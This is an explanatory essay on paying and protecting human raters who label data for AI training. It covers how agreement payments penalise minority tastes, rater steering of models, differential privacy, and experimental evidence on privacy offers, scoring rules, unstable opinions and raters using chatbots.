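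*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found much less difference between groups. When people ranked models by persuasiveness, every political, age and gender group produced nearly the same ranking as the whole sample. Agreement fell from 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30 to 0.78 for those over 70, but the oldest group had only 58 people.

Groups can agree on which model is best while their members disagree about particular answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the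 two. Preferred values varied widely within every country, so sorting raters by country would leave most of the disagreement.

The same researchers had 21 language models answer these requests in English. Nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to one request in the ordinary way, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values or no answer emphasising security. Raters who compare such similar answers may seem to agree more than they do, because they never see the options they would disagree about.

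Zhang, Milli and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model for four responses that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. A developer who wants to learn about different tastes should therefore use more varied responses, but agreement payments are most likely to fail on pairs of such responses.

### What agreement payments do to a minority

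In the bonus-penalty payment, Ana compares a with a′. She earns money if her answer matches that of Ben, who compares a″ with a′, and loses money if it matches that of Cleo, who compares a″ with a. Suppose that for four fifths of raters, a′ scores 1, a″ scores 0.5 and a scores 0. For the other fifth, a scores 1 and a′ scores 0. Ana belongs to the minority, so she prefers a, and she knows how common each taste is.

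If Ben shares Ana's taste, he chooses a″ over a′ with probability 0.62, and if he belongs to the majority, the probability is 0.38. Averaged over the two groups, it is 0.427. By the same reasoning, Cleo chooses a″ over a with probability 0.573. Ana's expected payment for an honest label, in dollars, is

$$(2\times 0.427-1)-(2\times 0.573-1)\approx -0.29$$

If she lies, she can expect to earn 29 cents. Clicking at random earns nothing on average, but even that pays better than honesty. Larger payments would make the problem worse because they also increase the reward for lying.

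In general, if a share m of raters have Ana's taste and the rest have the opposite one, an honest label earns her

$$0.49\,(2m-1)$$

Members of the majority earn 29 cents instead of the 49 cents they would earn if everyone agreed with them. When the two groups are the same size, raters earn zero on average whatever they report, so the payment gives them no reason to read the responses.

A rater with ordinary tastes can also lose money on a pair where they happen to prefer the less popular response, but those losses fall on different people each time. Here the same people lose money on every contested pair. A minority rater who doesn't initially know how common each taste is could learn it from their pay, because after about 90 honest labels on pairs like this one, their average payment would typically be two standard deviations below zero.

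If every minority rater gave in and reported a′, the share of labels for a′ would rise from 64 to 78 percent. The fitted score gap would increase from 0.57 to 1.3, and the developer would think raters agree far more than they do.

The other agreement payments fail in the same way. Under the payment for whole rankings, with two responses and $1 at stake, a minority rater who prefers a expects to lose 28 cents by being honest and gain 28 cents by lying. In the private survey about abortion, if 36 percent of people prefer y₁ and everyone knows it, someone with that preference loses 53 cents by telling the truth and earns $1.13 by lying. Ghosh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone is equally likely to hold any given combination of answer and privacy cost, and that people learn about others only from their own answer.

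Chen and colleagues illustrate their warning about polarized tastes with a phone buyer who wants the newest technology, but who might do better to misreport because the payment depends on two people who care more about price and reliability. Chen and colleagues still think it is reasonable to assume that raters are alike in advance when judging the quality of language model outputs, where they expect wide agreement. This assumption seems right for questions like the medication dose, but not for many of the choices that Zhang, Milli and colleagues offered.

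### Comparing raters only with their own group

One possible fix is to compare Ana only with people who share her taste. If Ben and Cleo were both in the minority, she would earn an average of 49 cents for an honest label.

Chen and colleagues also designed a payment for social networks that rewards people for matching a friend and penalizes them for matching a stranger on the same question. A platform could treat members of a rater's own group as friends and members of the other group as strangers. On the contested pair, an honest label would then earn a rater in either group about 92 cents, since it tends to match the rater's own group and differ from the other. But on a pair where the groups have the same tastes, the bonus and penalty cancel out, so raters earn nothing for reading carefully.

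Chen and colleagues tested the network version on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. The question was whether a user listened to a particular artist. Honest answers would have earned an average of 0.42 for Britney Spears but only 0.14 for the Beatles. The researchers cite a conjecture by Daskalakis and colleagues that fans of divisive pop artists may form tight clusters of friends.

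To match raters by group, the platform has to know which group each rater belongs to. On questions about abortion or religious observance, the useful groups are political and religious, and a privacy scheme is supposed to hide who belongs to them. Broad groups such as countries wouldn't be enough, because people in the same country differ so much. The more closely a group matches its members' tastes, the more membership reveals about them. The platform also needs at least three raters from the same group for each set of responses, which could be hard to arrange for a small minority. Payments would also reveal more, since a rater who knows the payment rule can infer a peer's group as well as the peer's label.

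Fleischer and Lyu's contract doesn't help here, because the platform can't check religion or political opinion. If it asks raters to declare their own group instead, a minority rater can declare the majority group and label as its members would. This earns 49 cents on average, the same as reporting both group and label honestly, so a rater who would pay even a cent to keep their real group private does better by lying. Raters could also earn more by claiming to belong to whichever group has the most predictable opinions. If that group's score gaps were twice as large, imitating its members would earn 92 cents.

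Another option is for the rating software to add noise to the group labels before the platform sees them. If it randomizes each rater's label once, by randomized response at ε = 1, 73 percent of people keep their true label. Because the majority is so much larger, the majority members mislabeled as minority outnumber the minority members labeled correctly, and only 40 percent of the people marked as minority belong to that group. An honest minority rater would still lose about 18 cents per label on average. For a group that makes up 20 percent of raters, honesty breaks even only when ε reaches about 1.7. For a group of 5 percent, ε has to be about 3, at which point 95 percent of group labels are correct. The smallest groups, which may have the most to fear from exposure, would therefore get the least privacy protection.

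The platform could correct for the flips, since it knows how often they happen. At ε = 1, it would pay each rater 1.58 times what they would earn against their recorded group, minus 0.58 times what they would earn against the other group. Averaged over the flips, an honest minority rater would again earn 49 cents. But the 27 percent whose group had flipped would lose about $1.06 on every honest label, and they could soon work this out from their pay. Redoing the random flip for every label would spread these losses across raters, but each flip would reveal more about the rater's group. Either way, hiding the group does little good if the platform also collects hundreds of unprotected labels on contested pairs, since those labels reveal it.

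A platform could also infer groups from the labels themselves. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes earlier work by Dumoulin and colleagues in which one rater likes short answers and another likes long ones. A model that assumes a single rater who likes both gets their preferences wrong, but a model that allows for a mixture of raters can recover both tastes, even if no label carries a rater's name. The method works only if the number of raters is known, and Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated it only on artificial data. If a platform based payments on inferred groups, it would create a record of each rater's likely politics or religion without having asked for it. Raters who always choose the longer response would also form a group of their own, agree with one another perfectly and earn more than anyone else.

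Self-consistency checks don't compare raters with a group, so someone with unusual tastes earns as much as anyone else. But they pay no more for honesty than for a consistent lie. A minority rater who always reports the majority's view passes every check and keeps their own opinion private. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the checks also can't detect a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

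Removing inconsistent raters can also change which opinions the developer hears. In the same paper's experiments, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had shared everyone else's opinions and their errors had been balanced, the averages should have moved much less. The removed raters may have been careless in one direction, or they may have been inconsistent because the questions were difficult.

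### One rater who wants to steer the model

The raters discussed so far care about money, effort and privacy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the finished model instead. Each rater scores a response by giving their own weight to each of its features. The developer estimates these weights from the labels and chooses the model with the highest average score across all raters. A training method is strategyproof if honest labeling is best for every rater, whatever the others do.

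One of their examples shows why the usual approach isn't strategyproof. (The features' names are added here.) Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth. Response a has 0.5 of each, and response b has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, a has a total score of 1 and b has 0.75, so the developer trains the model to answer like a. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail, by regularly choosing the colder of two equally detailed responses. The reported totals are then 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so the developer chooses b. Rater 1's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to zero.

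In the worst case, a single rater can do much more damage. Suppose 100 raters care slightly about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and one more rater wants slang. Response a scores 0.990 for accuracy. Response b scores 0.1 for slang and 0.995 for emoji, which nobody cares about. If the rater who wants slang claims to love emoji, with the maximum weight of 1, the total for b is 0.995 and the developer chooses it over a, whose total is 0.990. The raters' true total satisfaction then falls from 0.990 to 0.1, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

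Raters can easily exaggerate when they report their preferences only by clicking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who give accuracy a weight of 0.01 choose the more accurate response barely more than half the time, so a rater who chooses emoji more regularly than that will seem to care far more than everyone else. The example depends on the other 100 raters being almost indifferent. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1, one rater's exaggeration would have little effect.

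### Why no training method can fully prevent steering

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method sometimes performs very badly. With k raters, the model it produces can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average score, no matter how many labels each rater gives.

The proof treats possible models as candidates in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three candidates must let one fixed voter decide every election. Suppose that voter is rater 1, who gives one model a score of 1 and every other model almost nothing. The remaining k − 1 raters give almost nothing to rater 1's favourite and all give 1 to the same other model. The rule picks rater 1's favourite, which has a total score of about 1, even though the other model has a total of about k − 1. If every rater instead has a different favourite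 but the same close second choice, the ratio of the chosen model's total to the highest total falls to 1/k.

Choosing the deciding rater at random doesn't help in that second example. Whoever decides will pick their own favourite and pass over the model that everybody likes almost as much. With 100 raters, the result could be about a hundredth as good as the best choice. This is a worst case, and raters who broadly agree would lose much less.

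To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. They assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's responses without affecting the others. Their method then works as follows:

1. For each rater, the developer estimates a separate set of weights from that rater's labels, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' weights, considering every value within the ranges.
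3. The developer chooses the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in those ranges.

A median is hard to manipulate. If three raters give warmth weights of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. If the third rater claimed a weight of 10, the median would still be 0.2. The first rater could change it only by claiming a weight above 0.2, which would move the median further from the −0.4 they want.

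With exact weights, honesty would be best for everyone. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n labels per rater, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ is smaller when the pairs shown to the rater cover all the features well. The platform chooses the pairs, so raters can't affect κ. If all raters are honest, the stated bound on how far the model falls short of the best one is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

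$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the labels cover the features of the best model.

The second term, k√(d/n), makes the method impractical when there are many raters. With 10 features, 100 raters and 1,000 labels per rater, the term is 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10 million labels from each rater.

The first term also appears to need an extra assumption. The proof assumes the median weight is close to the average when there are many raters. This is true if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority has strong feelings. Suppose 80 percent of raters give informal language a weight of 0.1 and 20 percent give it −1. The median is 0.1, so the method makes the model as informal as possible. The average is −0.12, so the best model would be formal. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap between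 the median and the average.

The method uses no payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider an advantage, but without them it gives raters no reason to work carefully. It also requires a separate profile of every rater's tastes, which a privacy-conscious rater would not want the platform to have.

### Charging groups for their influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use payments to prevent steering. They imagine several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider chooses the language model that maximizes total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting, for example by giving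 the response they like least an even lower score.

Their solution is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm they cause to the others. A group's charge is

$$(\text{others' total without the group})-(\text{others' total with the group})$$

where both totals include the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

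Suppose the raters who wanted detail and those who wanted warmth were two such groups, their scores were in dollars, and the penalty was zero. Without group 1, the provider would choose response a, which is worth 50 cents to group 2. If group 1 is honest, the provider still chooses a, so group 1 pays nothing and keeps its full 50 cents of value. If group 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the provider chooses b and group 2 loses 50 cents. Group 1 then gets 75 cents of value but pays a 50-cent charge, leaving it with 25 cents.

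Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule a group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other groups report, and that an honest group's charge never exceeds the value it receives. For the training rules they study that respond smoothly to reports, any other payment rule that makes honesty best can change a group's charge only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. If noise can change each score by at most e, a group of w people can gain at most 2we by misreporting.

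They tested the rule with two simulated groups and Llama-2-7B, a small language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or the strength of its preference got a model it liked better, but the higher charge outweighed the gain. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie, and the provider chose from a limited set of blended models.

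Raters expect to earn money, not pay it, but the uniqueness result allows the platform to pay everyone a fixed fee and subtract the charge. The platform would also have to know how much others would pay, in dollars, for a model that suits them better, which is a harder problem because preference labels don't include that information. Calculating the exact charges also takes an extra training run for each participant, which might be practical for two departments but not for 10,000 raters. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation, such as using versions of the model saved partway through training. The charges would still only deter steering and wouldn't reward anyone for reading the responses.

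### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits steering without charges or medians. If training is ε-differentially private for everything a rater contributes, then changing all of that rater's labels can change the probability of any finished model by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the best possible model is worth U to a rater and the worst is worth nothing. The most the rater can gain by lying is then

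$$(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,U$$

The same bound gives the cost of lost privacy. At ε = 0.01, a rater who would pay $1,000 to get the model they want could gain at most about $10 by steering. If the rater gives 500 labels, that is 2 cents per label, so even a small reward for honesty could outweigh the gain. At ε = 8, the highest value in the experiments on protecting whole raters, the bound is too loose to be useful.

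The limit applies to honest raters as well, and it is tightest for small groups. If m raters act together, the most they can change the probability of an outcome is a factor of

$$e^{m\varepsilon}$$

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the finished model has a 10 percent chance of answering questions about sign language the way deaf users prefer. If five of the raters are deaf, their labels can raise this chance to at most 10.5 percent. Fifty deaf raters could raise it to at most 16.5 percent. With 500, the guarantee would allow a 148-fold increase, so it no longer limits them in practice. Privacy therefore does little to stop a large organised campaign, but it can keep a small minority from having any noticeable effect.

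The noise that protects raters' privacy can hide the effect of a small group's labels. A count at ε = 0.01 needs noise with an average size of 100 raters. The noise doesn't favour either side, and each honest label still adds one to the count. But nobody could see the effect of five labels, while 500 would stand out. A developer could give a small group more weight, but each member's labels would then affect the result more and need more noise to hide them.

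Training methods that drop outliers disadvantage minorities more, because they can remove raters who honestly want something different along with those who lie to steer the model. Coyne describes this as a cause of "majoritarian collapse", in which developers who meant the labels to represent the public treat a minority's preferences as noise.

Limiting influence also makes the problem with agreement payments worse. A minority rater who cares about the finished model has one good reason to stay honest, because honest labels move the model towards their own taste. At ε = 0.01, that influence is worth at most about $10 to the rater who values the right model at $1,000. Under the bonus-penalty payment, honesty costs a minority rater 59 cents on each contested pair. If 50 of the 500 pairs are contested, honesty costs about $29 in total, so the rater does better by copying the majority.

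## How people respond to privacy offers and scoring payments in experiments

The proofs for these payment schemes assume that people know what a loss of privacy is worth to them, understand ε, trust the payment rule and already have the opinion the buyer wants to collect. Researchers have tested all four assumptions, but mostly on shoppers, students and casual online workers rather than professional raters.

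### A $2 price for privacy

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card held $10 and was anonymous. The other held $12, but the researchers could link its purchases to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose from a printed description of both.

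| How the researchers made the offer | Shoppers | Chose the anonymous card |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper already holds the anonymous card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described second | 60 | 26.7% |
| Shopper already holds the $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

The final options were the same in every row, and swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and taking another. The difference between the two middle rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is much too large to be. Almost everyone in a fifth group, which chose between an identified $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, took the anonymous one, so shoppers seem to have understood the offer.

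Fleischer and Lyu's contract works only if the buyer can predict the acceptance rate, q, at a given price. At $2, the rate was 48 percent among shoppers who started with privacy and 90 percent among those who started without it. Suppose a platform measures q as 0.9 among people who expect tracking, then makes its offer to 300 people who expect privacy. If only 48 percent accept, the platform divides the 144 acceptances by 0.9 and estimates that the group has 160 people.

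In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's survey of Facebook users, the wording of the question swayed some groups more than others. If every type of person shifted by the same amount, the platform could correct its estimate using the observed acceptance rate, and it would still learn nothing about a person's type from a refusal.

Paid raters are mostly in the position of the shoppers who started with the $12 card. Mercor told Katya to install monitoring software before starting, so she never had privacy at work to sell. The fact that raters accept such terms doesn't show that they would sell their privacy cheaply if they had it by default. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy could value it less and so give up more of it, in a vicious circle. Their experiment can't show how far that goes, since each shopper made only one choice, about $2.

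Small incentives can also lead people to act against their stated privacy preferences. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied thousands of MIT students signing up for digital wallets. The students said they cared about privacy but gave up private data for convenience or a small reward. A small incentive also sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The order of the wallets on the screen affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences, and giving them more information about the trade-offs didn't help.

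A platform that asks raters for v may therefore get a much higher number than one that observes which offers they accept, and neither number is obviously the right one to pay. Raters have more at stake than a student choosing a wallet, so they may think harder about the offer. They may also be less free to refuse it, in which case their acceptance is weak evidence of how much they value the lost privacy.

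Privacy costs may also depend on factors that ε doesn't measure, such as resale. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* argues that earlier research concentrated on who can access data and neglected how resale affects people's willingness to share it. Suppose one laboratory uses labels only to train its own model and another also sells them, both with the same ε. A rater might reasonably want more money from the second, but the formula εv gives the same cost for both unless v differs between the laboratories.

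### Explaining ε

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people for *"I Need a Better Description"*. People cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy prevents, and were more willing to share data when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions of differential privacy then in use gave people expectations that some systems would not meet. For example, someone might expect that even the company collecting the data can't see their true answer. This is true with randomized response, but not if the company adds noise after collecting the answers.

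Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways of explaining ε with 963 people. Explaining the odds worked better than showing examples of noisy results or leaving ε out. People were also less willing to share data when a higher ε gave them weaker protection. This is encouraging, but the payment schemes' linear formula also requires the price a person asks to double when ε doubles, and a survey of willingness to share in imagined situations can't establish this.

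The odds for a single label are easy to explain. At ε = 1, a platform could tell raters that if 100 of them prefer y₁, its records will show about 73 preferring y₁ and 27 preferring y₂. It is harder to explain how privacy losses add up over months of work. For the earlier rater with 500 labels at ε = 0.01 each, a 1-in-1,000 chance of some bad outcome could become a 148-in-1,000 chance, which someone who understood the offer for one label would probably not guess. A platform could give each rater a running total, but the two surveys don't show whether raters would use it sensibly when deciding whether to continue.

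### Players who learned to agree

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on 1,988 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Groups of three or four played a game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player secretly received a candy from the same unseen house. The candies were M&M's and gummy bears, and M&M's made up 20 percent of them in one kind of house and 70 percent in the other. Players then reported which candy they had, and the game paid them by comparing their reports.

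In the first version, each player's pay depended on one other player's report:

| | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player reports M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player reports gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone is honest, each player earns 91 cents on average. If everyone reports M&M's, each earns $1.50. During the game, the share of groups in which everyone followed the second strategy rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent, while only about 5 percent ended up with everyone honest. (The researchers inferred strategies from each player's sequence of candies and reports.)

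The second version paid $1.50 for either kind of match, to make it harder for players to settle on one answer. By the end, 36 percent of groups were always reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Players couldn't talk to one another, but some said afterwards that they had chosen the candy that others were more likely to have.

Two further versions discouraged unanimous reports, as Kong and colleagues' fines are meant to do. In one, players earned only 15 cents each if everyone gave the same report, compared with an average of 50 cents if everyone was honest. Fewer than 2 percent of groups settled on M&M's, but none settled on honesty, and only 16 percent of players were honest throughout.

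For comparison, about 400 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, although they had no financial reason to be. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such payment schemes, concludes that peer prediction made reports less truthful in this experiment by encouraging people to coordinate on false ones.

The success of the flat fee doesn't carry over well to rating. Players could see their candy without effort, whereas a rater has to read for several minutes before having an honest preference to report. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. They also told players that false claims were acceptable and showed them what the others had reported in earlier rounds, and a rating platform would be unlikely to do either.

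The tendency to settle on the likely majority answer is more worrying. Players learned to do this in games that lasted about five minutes, and raters have months to learn it. A platform can make coordination harder by constantly changing each rater's peers, but raters could still coordinate by choosing the longer response, since everyone can see which one that is.

The game also used only an older kind of payment, with forecasts fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues' tests on sushi rankings can't show whether people would learn to exploit newer kinds of payment.

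### Telling people how the score works

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular version of the lottery payment that Miller and colleagues had suggested, in which the score sets the chance of winning a prize. They ran the experiment in a laboratory with about 60 students in each group. They told the students the probability, such as 80 percent, that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and the students only had to report it back.

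Everyone learned that honest answers gave the best chance of winning $8. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |
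| Results after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Results after each round: last two rounds | 34.1% | 40.5% |

Knowing the exact incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of the extra false reports erred towards 50 percent, and students' attitudes to risk didn't explain them. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed this bias.

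Students may have done this because it made the worse outcome much better while barely lowering their overall chance of winning. If the true probability of red is 80 percent, a student who reports it honestly has a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 percent chance if it is blue. Reporting 70 percent changes these chances to 91 and 51 percent. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 percent, a loss worth 8 cents. Several students wrote that they stayed near 50 percent because this gave them a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn it was.

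Raters could be tempted in the same way. In the first peer prediction example, a rater who prefers y₁ could lose one cent by being honest but is guaranteed at least 43 cents by lying, and lying reduces their average pay by only 6 cents. Unlike the students, who could shade their answers slightly, a rater who gives in reports the opposite preference.

Danz and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of gender and competition. As in the original study, men were more overconfident than women when participants had no numerical details of the payment, but the gap disappeared when participants knew the details. A payment rule that pushed everyone's answers closer together could similarly mislead a developer comparing the tastes of two groups of raters.

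Hiding the formula might work well for a single session. But the students who saw only their results started out as honest as those who saw no numbers, and became much less honest within ten rounds. A rater who checks their earnings every day for months is in a similar position. The platform could hide the result of each label and pay a weekly total, but then raters would have to trust its claim that honest labels earn more.

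In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*), payment rules that reward honesty in theory did not always produce better data than asking people for their beliefs without any reward. However, as in the candy game, participants didn't have to work for the information they reported.

### Field studies in which payments helped

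The best evidence for peer prediction comes from *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), a study of 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. The owners met in groups of about five neighbours and ranked one another on profits, income and assets. The researchers told half the groups that the rankings would affect who received grants of $100. In those groups, the correlation between the rankings and the true figures was 30 to 34 percent lower, and people favoured their relatives and close friends.

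Some groups also received payments under a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person ranks the others and predicts how the rest of the group will rank them. For a yes-or-no question, the rule works as follows:

1. It takes one peer's prediction of how many people will answer yes.
2. It raises that prediction if the person being paid answered yes, and lowers it if they answered no.
3. It pays the person according to how well the adjusted prediction matches a third person's answer.
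4. It adds a payment for the accuracy of the person's own prediction.

This removes one problem with the original peer prediction method, because the platform doesn't have to know the right forecasts for each pair. However, raters have to answer a second question about every pair, and the proof of honesty still assumes that everyone starts from the same correct beliefs.

Hussam and colleagues report that the payments made people's reports about others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve people's reports about themselves. In one of the paper's simpler analyses, a measure of how well the rankings followed the truth was 0.24 without grants at stake and 0.13 with them. Adding payments raised the 0.13 to 0.22, though chance could explain that increase. Payments made no difference when no grants were at stake.

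This suggests that payments could help most against raters who want to steer the model. But the neighbours were judging profits and assets, which are facts, and they knew one another well enough to do so. On average, they had visited each fellow group member 22 times in the previous month. A preference label is closer to a report about oneself, and the payments didn't improve those reports. A rater's peers also have no independent knowledge of what the rater likes.

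The researchers didn't explain the payment formula because many participants had little numerical training. Surveyors told them only that they could do no better than tell the truth. *Paying for the Truth* describes an earlier experiment in which Indian farmers reported on their neighbours. According to Hussam and colleagues' summary of the results, peer prediction with the same assurance improved accuracy about as much as a fully explained payment based on checking the facts later. Both did significantly better than no payment.

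Rigol and Roth, who ran the farmers' experiment, then estimated what participants believed about one another and confirmed that honesty would have paid best. A rating platform would need to do the same before telling its raters that honesty pays best. Under the agreement payments described earlier, that claim would be false for raters who hold the minority view on contested pairs, and people who do the work every day would eventually notice.

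*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) also found favourable evidence for peer prediction. On an online polling platform, it could perform similarly to prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That is useful for forecasts, which events eventually confirm or refute. For preference labels, a more relevant test would be whether peer payments get people to do effortful work before answering.

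### Opinions that change from one day to the next

Paying raters for honesty assumes that they have opinions to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for stable opinions in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people gave scores from 0 to 100. They paired very similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

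Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent repeats by hand and attributed 57 percent to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 32 percent to people forming an opinion on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages come from a small set of repeats that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how often people have no real opinion overall.

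In PluriHarms, 17 percent of people's harm scores differed by more than 30 points between prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a similar request in different words at 0. But the test used only seven pairs of prompts, and only three of them had equivalent meanings.

Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm, as described earlier, but it probably changed average scores less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract attributes a 13.2-point shift to the filtering. In the detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

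Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. Part of the gap could also come from the scale. A harsh rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and so will look more reliable than someone who uses the whole scale. If this is the main explanation, filtering by consistency would mostly remove moderate opinions.

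People's demographics, ideology and psychological traits did not predict inconsistency, so a platform can't use them to recruit consistent raters. People who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent scores, so carelessness probably isn't the whole cause.

Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring them out of 100, and someone whose scores vary may still prefer the same response each time. But in the small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often changed their choices too. Daily raters may become more consistent as they learn the guidelines, but they may be learning a rule rather than discovering what they like.

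Unstable opinions weaken agreement payments because they make peers less predictable. If half of the peers have no opinion and click at random, the honest rater who earned 11 cents from the bonus-penalty payment in the earlier example would average only 5.5 cents. When nobody has an opinion about a pair, honest raters earn nothing on average, while raters who share a rule, such as choosing the longer response, still earn money. A "no preference" option would help, since people answer surveys very differently when they can say they don't know. The two-answer payments described earlier would need new formulas to allow it.

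### Raters who let a chatbot choose

Raters can now have a language model answer for them instead of forming their own opinion. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them used a language model. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30 percent did. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half.

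These estimates don't transfer directly to comparisons. Writing a summary takes longer than choosing between two responses, so a worker saves more time by giving it to a language model. But the researchers could check the summaries for signs of a language model, and a rater who clicks on a response leaves no text to check. Chatbots have also become much better since 2023. A platform that records the screen could detect a rater pasting a pair into another window, but not one photographing it with a phone.

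Agreement payments would make using a chatbot more tempting. In the same bonus-penalty example, where honesty earns 11 cents, a chatbot that always picked the response most people prefer would earn 31 cents, because it wouldn't have the individual quirks that make a human's honest choice hard to predict. A chatbot that picked the more popular response only about 68 percent of the time, regardless of how close the pair was, would earn as much as an honest human. If all the raters used the same chatbot and it ranked responses consistently, they would each earn 67 cents, the same as if they all always chose the longer response.

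Privacy concerns give raters another reason to have a chatbot choose their labels. The labels then reveal the chatbot's preferences, so a rater who doesn't want a platform to know what they think about abortion can give the chatbot those pairs and still be paid. Compensation for lost privacy wouldn't prevent this if the platform paid it for every label, because the rater would receive the money without losing the privacy.
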